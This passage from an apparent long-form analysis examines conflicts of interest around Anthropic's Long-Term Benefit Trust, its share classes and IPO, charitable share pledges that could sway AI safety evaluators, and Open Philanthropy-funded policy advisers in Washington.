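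Matheny left within months of the announcement. Anthropic said he wanted to avoid potential conflicts with RAND's policy work. RAND advises the US government, and its head would have been choosing directors for a company that RAND's advice could help or hurt. Christiano left to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests companies' models. He could hardly have kept both roles, because federal ethics law treats the interests of an organisation an official serves much like the official's own.

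Matheny's reason also applies to some of his successors. Fontaine runs a think tank on national security, and Anthropic said it was appointing him for his expertise in that area. Anthropic and the US government have clashed badly over national security this year. Cuéllar led the Carnegie Endowment, another policy institute, for most of his time as a trustee. Anthropic has not explained how these cases differ from Matheny's. Either the later trustees judged this kind of conflict manageable, or RAND's work was closer to Anthropic's business than their institutes' work was.

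Less is known about why Bahl and Robinson left. When Anthropic (2026) introduced Cuéllar on 21 January, it also announced that the two had "concluded their terms". Trustees can renew their terms indefinitely, so this doesn't explain why they left. Both praised the company's leaders, as is usual in farewell statements.

Some recent lists of trustees include only Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke, which was correct in September 2026, after Cuéllar had left and before Stubbs joined. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported on 21 October that Stubbs had filled one of two open seats. The other was still empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Based on these dates, the trust has not had all five members since Matheny left in December 2023, and it had only three for more than a year from April 2024.

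### What "financially disinterested" leaves

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes the trust as an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees". When Bernanke joined, Anthropic explained that this means trustees hold no equity, do not share in the profits and are paid only for their time and service. The rule removes the financial interest that most conflict-of-interest laws address, and at a company worth around $1.5 trillion that interest could be large.

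It does not address the prospect of a trustee taking a job at Anthropic. Cuéllar joined the trust in January 2026, when he was planning to return to Stanford in the summer to lead two academic programmes. On 4 August Anthropic instead made him its first chief global affairs officer, reporting to its president, Daniela Amodei, according to *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026). Amodei also chairs the board, and in July Cuéllar had been one of four trustees with the power to elect most of its members.

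Cuéllar gave up his seat on the trust, as he had to. Before he left, the trustees added a director in April and a fellow trustee in July. It is not publicly known when the job talks began or whether he stayed out of any decisions while they were going on, as federal ethics law would have required of an official in his position. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient with Anthropic, and he has the kind of experience that any AI company would want in the post. But later trustees know that the company may hire from among them, and a trustee who would like such an offer has a reason not to annoy its executives. Anthropic could easily fix this by agreeing not to employ trustees for a year or two after they leave.

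Friendship can also create a conflict of interest, which a ban on owning shares doesn't prevent. In 2017 Christiano was Dario Amodei's housemate and his colleague at OpenAI. Six years later, Anthropic's board made Christiano a trustee, giving him a vote on who would supervise Amodei as chief executive. This is similar to the federal regulation's example of an official whose best friend is promoting a jet engine. Christiano may still have been an excellent trustee, since he knew more about the technical risks than anyone else in the group.

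Trustees' employers can also have interests that the trustees themselves lack. Robinson ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, which Open Philanthropy funded, and Open Philanthropy's donor Moskovitz held an early stake in Anthropic. This could have swayed Robinson only if he thought that his choice of directors could affect the stake's value and that the stake could affect his grants. That connection is too indirect to be much of a concern. A more direct conflict may be developing for Shah, because Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their shares and he runs a global health charity of the kind they might support.

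Anthropic has said that Bernanke will contribute his insight to its economic research as well as serve on the trust. The company's economists could learn a lot from him, but he would also be their colleague, and working together can create loyalty.

### The directors the trustees chose

In 2024 the trustees elected their first director, Jay Kreps, who ran the data software company Confluent. Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* emphasised his experience building technology companies. Luke Muehlhauser left the board at the same time to focus on his job at Open Philanthropy, which removed the board's clearest tie to effective altruism. The trust lost most of its own ties to the movement almost two years later.

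The next three appointees were Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. Hastings co-founded Netflix. Liddell, who joined in February 2026, had been chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors and deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first White House (Anthropic, 2026). Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined in April. Anthropic announced that his arrival gave the trust's appointees a majority on the board. It had promised in 2023 that this would happen within four years.

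The majority lasted only until May, when Kreps resigned. His reason is unconfirmed, though loops presumed that he had a conflict of interest, without identifying one. Kreps runs a software company, so an ordinary business conflict is plausible, but his resignation can't be used as an example of how Anthropic's board handles such conflicts.

His departure left the board with three directors elected by the trustees and three others, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. According to loops, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. The trustees had still not filled the seat on 7 October, less than three weeks before Anthropic filed to go public. He therefore had the casting vote for at least four months on a board where directors elected by the trustees were supposed to hold a majority.

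The trustees could have ended this by appointing one director. The Trust was short of members for much of that time, and finding a director for one of the world's most valuable companies takes time. But the trustees' right to elect a majority of the board is a check on the company only when they use it.

### The founders' vote and the employees' stock

Anthropic's listing created a second centre of power. The company now has five classes of stock, which its filing and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describe as follows.

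| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
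| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. Together the seven own about a tenth of the company and control 50.1% of the general vote, which issuing more stock does not dilute. If the founders can't reach a majority on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it.

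Outside investors have had less say since the listing. Before it, holders of preferred shares had their own board seat, which Razavi filled. Now the general vote decides all three seats that do not belong to the trust, and the founders can win that vote alone. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic but have no general vote because they hold Class N stock. Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it can skip some of the exchange's usual requirements for independent directors.

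The founders cannot elect the whole board, because the trustees still choose the majority. Whether the founders can bypass the trustees has changed over time.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who had worked on the trust's design, described three ways to amend it. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also do so, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could act without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this last route "a kind of failsafe" that protected shareholders from bad trustees, and the required supermajority was to grow over time. Anthropic defended this route on the grounds that the trust was an experiment and that few people get such a thing right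 the first time.

For three years the public could not check the details. The company's charter, which loops examined as it stood in early October 2026, contained no way for other shareholders to override the trust. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent. The failsafe therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

Anthropic published the agreement on 26 October. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists it as one of 33 exhibits to the company's filing, alongside an agreement among the founders. Mowshowitz (2026) read the main document closely and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

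Employees' Class E stock matters because, on Mowshowitz's reading, the founders need employees on their side to defeat the trustees. The stock pays nothing and carries a vote on only a few subjects. Rijo reports that employees who join a competitor lose it.

OpenAI's crisis suggests how such a vote might go. Most of its employees threatened to leave, and the board reinstated Altman within days. If Anthropic's trustees ever used their directors to remove Dario Amodei, employees would not need to threaten to leave, because they and the founders would have a legal way to respond. That is safer for the company than a mass walkout, and it might also be fairer, since many people at Anthropic understand the risks of its models better than the trustees do.

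The people who can overrule the trustees have the most money at stake. Class E stock has no value in itself, but AI companies usually pay their staff partly in ordinary shares, and the founders are billionaires on paper. Anthropic created the trust so that people without a financial interest could decide when profit and safety conflicted, but in the most serious disputes the final decision could return to people who have such an interest.

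### Powerless, opaque or a real check

Some of the earliest criticism of the trust appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* noted that shareholders could apparently overrule the trustees and that Anthropic had not disclosed how many shareholders that would take. The omission was serious because an override would be close to impossible if 95% of shareholders had to agree, but a two-thirds threshold might require only the founders, the staff and a few friendly investors.

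The post also raised the question of who can sue the trustees if they fail in their duty to humanity. The trust's lawyers named only the company, which the trustees oversee, and groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. They did not name the public or the state attorney general, who can sue the directors of a charity such as OpenAI's nonprofit.

Other critics objected to the secrecy. loops wanted Anthropic to publish both the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which might have restricted how the trustees chose directors. Bilanz called the trust opaque on 22 October, four days before the filing. The filing addressed much of this complaint. Rijo's list of exhibits does not name a voting agreement, though it includes a stockholders' agreement. Voting agreements among a private company's investors usually end when the company goes public. Anthropic deserves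 only limited credit for releasing the trust agreement, because it did so when it was about to ask the public for money.

The filing also makes it seem less likely that Amazon and Google would join forces to abolish the trust, as a reader might have feared in 2024. Their stock is non-voting, which leaves them poorly placed to try. Mowshowitz instead sees the danger to the trustees as coming from inside the company.

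There is a decent case that the trust is a real check. Its stock has no expiry date, and the founders can't elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz expects the trust to end up running Anthropic once enough of the founders have left, because the Class F share will then lapse and nobody else will have comparable power. The trustees have also done their job, though slowly, by putting four experienced outsiders on the board, so an executive who wanted to hide a safety problem would now have to hide it from directors who don't owe him their seats.

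No public record shows the trustees using their power against the founders, such as by removing a director or forcing Anthropic to change its plans. The threat may be enough, the founders and trustees may have agreed about everything important, or the trustees may be reluctant to start a fight they might lose. Outsiders can't tell which. The trust doesn't seem powerless, since it can fill a majority of the board, but it protects Anthropic's mission much better against outside investors than against the company's own founders and employees.

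### Fewer EA ties and less expertise on AI risk

The trust lost most of its expertise on AI risk before its ties to effective altruism declined. Most of the first group's expertise came from Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment, and Matheny, who had long worked on catastrophic risks. Both had left by April 2024, when all three remaining trustees had ties to effective altruism. Two of them, Shah and Bahl, came from global health, and their ties were to the part of the movement that works on problems such as clean water and deworming. Bahl and Robinson left 21 months after the trust lost its AI safety specialist.

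Nobody has replaced him. Anthropic's filing lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise that trustees should have, followed by national security, public policy and social enterprise. Fontaine covers national security, Bernanke economic policy and Shah social enterprise. Stubbs is a physicist who advises the government on defence and technology and uses AI in his research. None of the four has made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz described the trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", which fits both its members and the directors they have chosen.

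The newer trustees may still take the risks seriously. On joining, Fontaine said that transformative AI was "on the near-term horizon", and Bernanke called the range of possible outcomes enormous. Statements in a company's press release are weak evidence, but a past job at an EA charity is about equally weak evidence that a trustee would be strict.

The trust has become more independent in two respects. No sitting trustee runs an effective altruist organisation, as Robinson did, and none is known to have shared a house with the chief executive. Bernanke, a Nobel laureate and former Federal Reserve chair, does not need Anthropic's approval or a foundation's grant for his standing. Investors would notice if he resigned in protest, which gives him some leverage beyond his formal powers.

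The Trust's ties to EA funders have weakened less than the trustees' names suggest. Open Philanthropy has funded work at CNAS, Fontaine's employer, as well as at the employers of several founding trustees. If such grants count as an EA tie for Matheny, they should count for Fontaine too. In both cases the grant went to a large institution with many other donors, and it does not show what either man believes.

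Independence from Anthropic is harder to judge, and it depends partly on the trustees' expertise. A former central banker can tell when a chief executive is ignoring the board or breaking the company's own rules, but is less likely to notice that the tests behind a safety report were too easy. Trustees who can't judge the tests themselves have to rely on someone who can, and the most readily available experts work for Anthropic. The trustees could pay for outside advice instead, but it is not publicly known whether they do.

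The trustees could also use the fifth seat to deal with this. Appointing a specialist in AI risk would restore the expertise the trust lost when Christiano left. It would probably also bring back a tie to effective altruism, because Coefficient Giving and its predecessor have funded so much of the field. If the tie were a past grant or fellowship, the trustees could disclose it and lose very little. A current job at an organisation that hopes for donations from Anthropic's founders or staff would be a better reason to look for someone else.

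## Anthropic shares and the charities that judge the company

Anthropic's trustees may not own its shares, but some of the charities that study, test or criticise the company could soon depend on them. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, offering 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026). The company, its founders and its staff have promised a large part of what they own to charity. Many of these donors worry about advanced AI, so AI safety groups may receive much of the money.

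### The first investors

Pollard reports that Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, two of Anthropic's founders, once spent a car ride discussing which charitable causes could do the most good. They were doctoral students then, long before they had much money to give. This interest, and a shared worry about AI, connected the founders to effective altruists years before any investment did.

In May 2021, a few months after its founders left OpenAI, Anthropic raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn. Other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and a nonprofit called the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Tallinn and Moskovitz were already two of the largest funders of AI safety work and paid for much of the outside scrutiny of AI companies. Their investments made them part-owners of Anthropic.

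Investing in Anthropic probably looked like a way of supporting safety at the time. The founders had left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders were not taking safety seriously enough, and for most of Anthropic's history people in AI safety were among its closest allies, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan 2026). An investor who wanted AI to go well could expect to make much the same decisions as one who wanted Anthropic to do well. The two aims diverge when someone asks whether Anthropic itself is dangerous.

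The largest early investment linked to the movement came from FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. FTX supplied about $500 million of the $580 million that Anthropic raised in April 2022, and went bankrupt that November. Its bankruptcy managers sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay customers and other creditors, so FTX's investment no longer gives anyone in the movement a stake in Anthropic.

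### What the founders, staff and company have promised

The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which is $112 billion worth of shares at the offer price. If they all do so, each will still have about $4 billion in shares and therefore a large personal interest in the share price. The pledge also gives them an unselfish reason to want a high price, because the extra money could pay for vaccines or safety research. An executive who would be ashamed to play down a risk for personal profit might find it easier to justify doing so for charity.

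According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), Anthropic describes the pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They are not legally binding, and the founders have not settled the amounts, timing or recipients.

About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in its share-donation programme. The company adds three shares for every one that a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for every one that a newer employee pledges. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that all shareholders bear the cost of the match, and that Anthropic showed prospective investors a large non-cash expense for its charitable giving.

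Giving was part of Anthropic's culture early on. Stock (2026), in *Effective Altruism’s big payday*, cites a former employee who remembers an interviewer asking whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity. He said yes, unsure whether the job offer depended on his answer, but resigned before he received any shares. One person's memory does not establish a hiring policy, but it suggests that some early pledges may not have been entirely voluntary.

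Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, into a new Public Benefit Fund, which it wholly owns. When it announced the plan in October, it had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO*, 2026). By late November it had promised to publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months.

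| Source of gifts | Worth at $83 a share | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | The founders can change their minds |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No announced overseers, recipients or timetable |
| Company's match of staff gifts | About $46 billion | Depends on what staff give |
| Staff pledges | About $20 billion | An outside estimate |

The figures for staff pledges and the match come from estimates by the news site TechCrunch. Canelakes reports these estimates at $95 a share, and the table converts them to the offer price. The four rows total about $248 billion, compared with the $617 billion Americans gave to charity in 2025.

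It is uncertain how much of this money will reach effective altruist causes. The critic Émile Torres, who calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization", predicted in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) that a huge amount of money would flow to the movement. Some of the money will go elsewhere. The US treasury secretary said that at least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings scheme for children. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

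AI safety is such a small field, however, that even a tiny share of this money would greatly increase its funding. Just 1% of the staff pledges and the company's match would be about $660 million, more than the field's main funders together gave in 2025, by the estimates in the *AI safety funder bulletin*.

### The votes that two charities gave up

Two charities that already own Anthropic shares have given their votes to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Rijo found the documents, called irrevocable proxies, among the exhibits to the company's filing. A proxy lets one person vote shares that belong to someone else, and the owner cannot take back an irrevocable one at will. The charities can gain or lose money as the share price moves, but they cannot vote those shares against Amodei.

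This makes little difference to who controls Anthropic, because the founders can already win any general vote if they agree. The proxies would matter most if the founders disagreed.

The two charities have a shareholder's financial interest in Anthropic, but their shares give them no power to make the company more careful. There may be an innocent explanation, since many charities would rather not take sides in company votes, and founders in many industries try to keep control as ownership spreads. But if later gifts come with similar terms, the founders could give away most of their wealth without giving outsiders much more say in how the company is run.

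### How a gift could sway a judgement

Most of the charities hoping for this money have no duty to judge Anthropic. GiveDirectly, for example, sends cash to poor households, and nobody relies on it to say whether an AI model is safe. It has spent months preparing to grow, and has arranged a larger supply of the cheap mobile phones people need to receive its payments. If Anthropic's staff give it $100 million, the recipients will be better off.

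By contrast, an evaluator's primary interest, in Dennis Thompson's terms, is an accurate verdict on the model, and its secondary interest is the money that pays its staff. If a donor had given an evaluator $100 million in Anthropic shares at the first day's closing price of $97.17, the evaluator would have received about 1.03 million shares.

Nolan reported that Anthropic's market value closed at about $1.76 trillion that day and had slipped "closer to a $1 trillion market cap" by 28 November. These two figures almost certainly rest on different counts of Anthropic's shares. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) put the value at the same close more than $400 billion lower. If Nolan's two figures were comparable, a fall to exactly $1 trillion would have reduced the $100 million gift to $57 million.

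The larger figure is "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares that staff and others have a right to but don't yet own. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, found the same confusion before the listing, when a single price range produced headline values from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion. The amount the evaluator could get for its gift depends only on the share price.

| Share price | When | Value of the gift |
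|---|---|---|
| $97.17 | Close on 19 November | $100 million |
| $87.64 | Close on 23 November | $90 million |
| $73.85 | Low in the week of 23 November | $76 million |
| $106.45 | Close on 30 November | $110 million |
| $119.68 | Close reported on 3 December | $123 million |

The last three prices come from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). The gift would have lost about a quarter of its value within days and then more than recovered. The difference between its value at the low and at the December price would fund an evaluator that spends $20 million a year for more than two years.

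A single critical test report would probably not move the shares of a company this size much. If it did lower the price by 1%, the evaluator would lose about $1 million, an unwelcome loss but one it could survive. The financial interest is much stronger when a charity takes a position on policy. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more powerful ones. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of its business plan. If a charity with $100 million in Anthropic shares campaigned for the ban and succeeded, it would lose a lot of money.

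It could avoid this problem by selling the shares as soon as it received them. But it would still have an interest in receiving the next gift, and I suspect that interest matters more.

 Shares can be sold in an afternoon, but a donor's good opinion takes years to earn and one harsh report can lose it.

Anthropic's employees might be unusually forgiving of charities that criticise the company. Many of them took their jobs because they worry about AI, and some may want to pay for tough outside tests of their employer. More than 2,000 of them are in the giving programme, so a charity that offends one can approach another. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, and he expects midsize donors to become important. But these donors all work for the same company, and how much they can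 give depends on its share price.

Anthropic's own gifts raise the problem more directly, because the money comes from the company being judged. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on the labour market. Economists who take the money may find that their funder's products put people out of work, and would have to publish that. The Public Benefit Fund could create the same problem on a much larger scale. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% rise in value above a baseline, reportedly the $83 offer price. The price would reach the first threshold at about $124.50 a share, and it came within $2 of that in early December. The extra shares would be worth around $42 billion, so every charity hoping for a grant from the fund has a reason to want the price to reach the threshold.

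### Safeguards and their limits

Moskovitz and Tuna's transfer of their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 is the clearest safeguard so far, since they can no longer get richer from those shares. It is a weaker safeguard for the groups they fund, because if the nonprofit eventually spends its gains on grants, the size of those grants will still depend on Anthropic's share price. The nonprofit's name is not public, so outsiders can't check who runs it or whom it pays.

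Lock-ups, which stop insiders from selling for a set period after a listing, delay the money but do not remove the conflict. Most holders must wait up to 180 days (until mid-May 2027) and the founders up to 365, though some of the founders' shares may be released after about 180 days. Both periods could end earlier, after the company reports certain quarterly results. Underwriters use lock-ups to keep a flood of shares from pushing down the price, not to protect charities' independence. Lock-ups may temporarily make the conflict worse, because until the spring a safety group can hope for a gift from almost anyone at Anthropic but has nothing yet to disclose.

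Much of the staff's money will pass through donor-advised funds. A donor puts shares into an account at a sponsoring charity, takes the tax deduction immediately, and recommends grants later. The accounts have no annual payout requirement, so the money can stay there for years. Adam Nash runs Daffy, one of the providers Anthropic works with. He expects young AI workers to give faster than earlier donors did. He has a business interest in saying so, but he also knows his customers better than most people do.

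Donor-advised funds can also hide who gave. The sponsoring charity's tax return lists the groups it paid, but not which account holder recommended each grant. A reader who looked up an evaluator's funding might see only the sponsor's name, with no sign that the money came from Anthropic shares. One advantage is that an evaluator can't try to please donors it doesn't know. But donors and grantees in this small field go to the same conferences and sometimes share houses, so a charity's director may know where an "anonymous" grant came from.

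A charity that evaluates AI companies could sell donated shares on the day it receives them, publish the total it gets from the staff of each company it tests, and refuse gifts above a set percentage of its budget. Refusing all such gifts would be safest, but the charity would lose the most money. Because charities can still refuse most of these gifts, disclosure could work well here, as it did in Sah and Loewenstein's experiments.

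### From the funder to the company

Both money and people have moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its safety planning, including the policy that sets out which precautions its models need. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and owns shares worth about $20 billion at the offer price. The safety rules he joined to work on could slow the company down, and his household would have a fortune at stake even if she gave most of her shares away.

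The job made little difference to that interest, which dates from 2021. For part of that time, Karnofsky helped run the largest funder of AI safety while his wife helped run a leading AI company. Open Philanthropy's published policies did not require it to disclose which grants he stayed out of. Now that Anthropic is listed, the rules are stricter in one respect, because Item 404 covers the pay of a director's husband.

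Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, also left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, after almost seven years. He had led a team that examined the beliefs behind Open Philanthropy's spending on AI, such as how soon transformative systems might arrive and how likely they were to cause a catastrophe. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he recalled that the team wanted thoughtful readers to be able to follow its reasoning and say where it went wrong, even if they did not trust the organisation's staff. His new job was to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the written constitution that describes how it should behave.

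Carlsmith thought this work was important and that he could do it well. But he also saw a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future, and did not think that his new employer or any other company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He showed the post to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it.

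His case is less troubling than Karnofsky's, since he was mainly a researcher and no close relative of his is known to own part of the company. Readers can still judge his earlier reports on AI risk by their arguments. What he writes about Anthropic from now on deserves more caution, because he may be paid partly in shares and because employees rarely publish everything they think about their employer. Outside critics have also lost one of their more careful thinkers. Whether the move makes the world safer depends on how much he can change from inside the company. Open Philanthropy made the same bet with Karnofsky's seat at OpenAI.

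### What Anthropic's leaders have said about effective altruism

Dario Amodei said in a 2023 podcast interview that he did not consider himself an effective altruist, though he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". In 2025 his sister Daniela told Wired that she was "not the expert on effective altruism", did not identify with the terminology and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term".

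An anonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum accused Anthropic of not being consistently honest about its connection to the movement. The company's ties to it include the marriage of its president, Daniela Amodei, to a co-founder of GiveWell. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, adds that the couple's 2017 wedding website described them as "both excited about effective altruism". Her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog in 2010 about whether to donate $10,000 to a group that fought tuberculosis in adults or one that vaccinated children in Africa. He leaned towards the tuberculosis group because he thought an adult's death was perhaps two or three times as bad as an infant's. He later changed his mind, according to a New York Times investigation that traced his involvement in the movement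 back to 2008.

Dario Amodei rejected the label but admitted his sympathy for effective altruism, which would have given listeners roughly the right idea. Daniela Amodei's answer is harder to defend. She may well have stopped identifying with the movement in the eight years after her wedding, and she is entitled to say so. But a Wired reader who knew nothing else would have wrongly concluded that she had only a passing acquaintance with it.

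Shultz overreaches in the other direction. He divides Anthropic's newly rich employees into open effective altruists, those "hiding in plain sight" and those merely curious about the movement. No employee could disprove the second description, because a denial would count as hiding. Torres also overreaches by calling Anthropic an effective altruist organisation largely because its chief executive was an early member of the movement, which is weak evidence about a company of 5,300 people.

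In assessing conflicts of interest, facts that people can check matter more than how the siblings label themselves. Daniela Amodei's marriage and shares would be the same whatever she called herself. Her remark is a reason to be careful about relying on Anthropic's leaders to disclose such ties voluntarily.

### Whether the movement is too close to restrain Anthropic

On the day of the listing, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists had become entangled with the AI industry and were too willing to let machines inherit the future, and called on "humanists" to take the lead instead. The essay appeared in AI Frontiers, which the Center for AI Safety publishes. That nonprofit has received grants from Open Philanthropy, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. Neither tie makes Williams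 wrong, but a reader who discounts effective altruists' praise of Anthropic because of their ties has the same reason to scrutinise criticism published by the Center.

The ties in this case give Williams a good deal of support. The movement's largest donor invested in Anthropic at the start, a former head of the movement's largest grantmaker works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, and many of the movement's charities hope for gifts from Anthropic's staff. A group could go easy on such a company without being corrupt. Its director might put off a critical report until after a fundraising meeting, or spend the year studying a competitor's model instead, and honestly believe that the decision was made for other reasons.

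Nine days later, Nolan described what looks like the opposite, an open break between Anthropic and prominent people in AI safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks, told her that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, spoke at the protest outside its headquarters. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company was trying to create a "race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision.

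This shows that closeness to Anthropic has not silenced the whole field. It is weaker evidence about effective altruists, because Nolan's account of the break is mostly about people in AI safety, a group that only partly overlaps with effective altruism. Adler's work at OpenAI and his worries about AI do not make him a member of the movement. The people who speak most freely may also be the ones who expect nothing from Anthropic's donors. If so, their protests are compatible with Williams's argument.

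Mowshowitz, who has criticised Anthropic at length, concluded from its filing that the company would not slow down on its own and wanted any slowdown to apply to the whole industry. Public anger has not changed that position. To restrain Anthropic, its critics would need something it cannot ignore, such as a law, a regulator or the loss of staff it depends on. Effective altruists may have more influence than most outsiders over whether staff leave, because so many of them know people who work there.

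Williams is probably right that the movement should not be the main check on Anthropic, because many of its members and charities stand to gain from the company's success. The stronger claim, that effective altruists can no longer oppose the company, is unproven. Most of the staff's shares were still locked up when the critics spoke out in November, so few safety groups had yet had to choose between accepting a large gift and publishing a harsh report. If groups that accept the money after the spring of 2027 become noticeably quieter about Anthropic than groups that refuse it, that will be much better evidence for the claim than Williams had on the day of the listing.

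## Foundation-funded AI advisers in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI advisers in Congress and federal agencies. Two months later it reported that RAND, which had received large Open Philanthropy grants, had helped write President Biden's executive order on AI. Taking the two stories together, critics said that a funder with firm views on AI risk, whose main donor had invested in Anthropic, seemed to be advising the government through people whom lawmakers thought were neutral.

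### From a foundation to a senator's office

The advisers in the October story came from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains experts in AI and biotechnology and helps them find temporary policy jobs. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot described its origins in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He had worked at OpenAI for a few months as a contractor, then helped launch CSET, the Georgetown think tank whose main funder was Open Philanthropy. There he noticed that people who understood the technology struggled to get policy jobs because they lacked policy experience. His co-founder, Joan Gass, had been managing director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to The Org's *Joan Gass*.

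The money reached a fellow's desk in four steps:

1. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna supplied most of Open Philanthropy's funds.
2. Open Philanthropy incubated the fellowship on a trial basis, with Zwetsloot running it independently, and provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class. It then helped Horizon to become a separate charity. Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile that draws on tax returns, lists $11.8 million in general support from Good Ventures, the couple's foundation.
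3. Horizon gave the fellows about ten weeks of part-time training. In 2023 it paid most of them a base salary of $105,000, and recent graduates $70,000.
4. Each fellow and host office chose each other, and the fellow worked there full-time for a year or two.

Lazzaro (2023) summarised Politico's findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. More than a dozen fellows were working in Congress, agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI with the majority leader, each had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and for two congressional committees.

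Lazzaro overstated the secrecy of this influence by calling it covert. Horizon had publicly announced that summer that its fellows were starting work in agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, and the Daily Caller News Foundation quoted the announcement. Horizon also listed the fellows on its website. It is not publicly known what Horizon told each office about its own funders. An aide could have found Open Philanthropy's grants online in a few minutes, but a senator reading a memo from someone in the office has little reason to look up who pays that person.

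The fellow who had worked at OpenAI may have had the most direct conflict of interest of anyone in the story, because a licensing law could have changed the value of any stake they still held in the company. That conflict would have been unrelated to Horizon's funders or selection process.

### Who may pay a government adviser

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets universities, nonprofits and some other organisations lend their employees to federal agencies and keep paying them. The Act was written mainly for agencies, and members of Congress take outside-funded fellows under the House's and Senate's own ethics rules, although Lazzaro wrote that the Act also covers fellows on Capitol Hill.

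The government sometimes reimburses the outside employer for the salary of an adviser on loan. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used released government records to trace one such loan. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and brought in Ben Buchanan, a senior CSET researcher, to work on AI policy. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed it every month. His White House salary therefore did not depend on Open Philanthropy, although his old job depended heavily on its money because it had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021.

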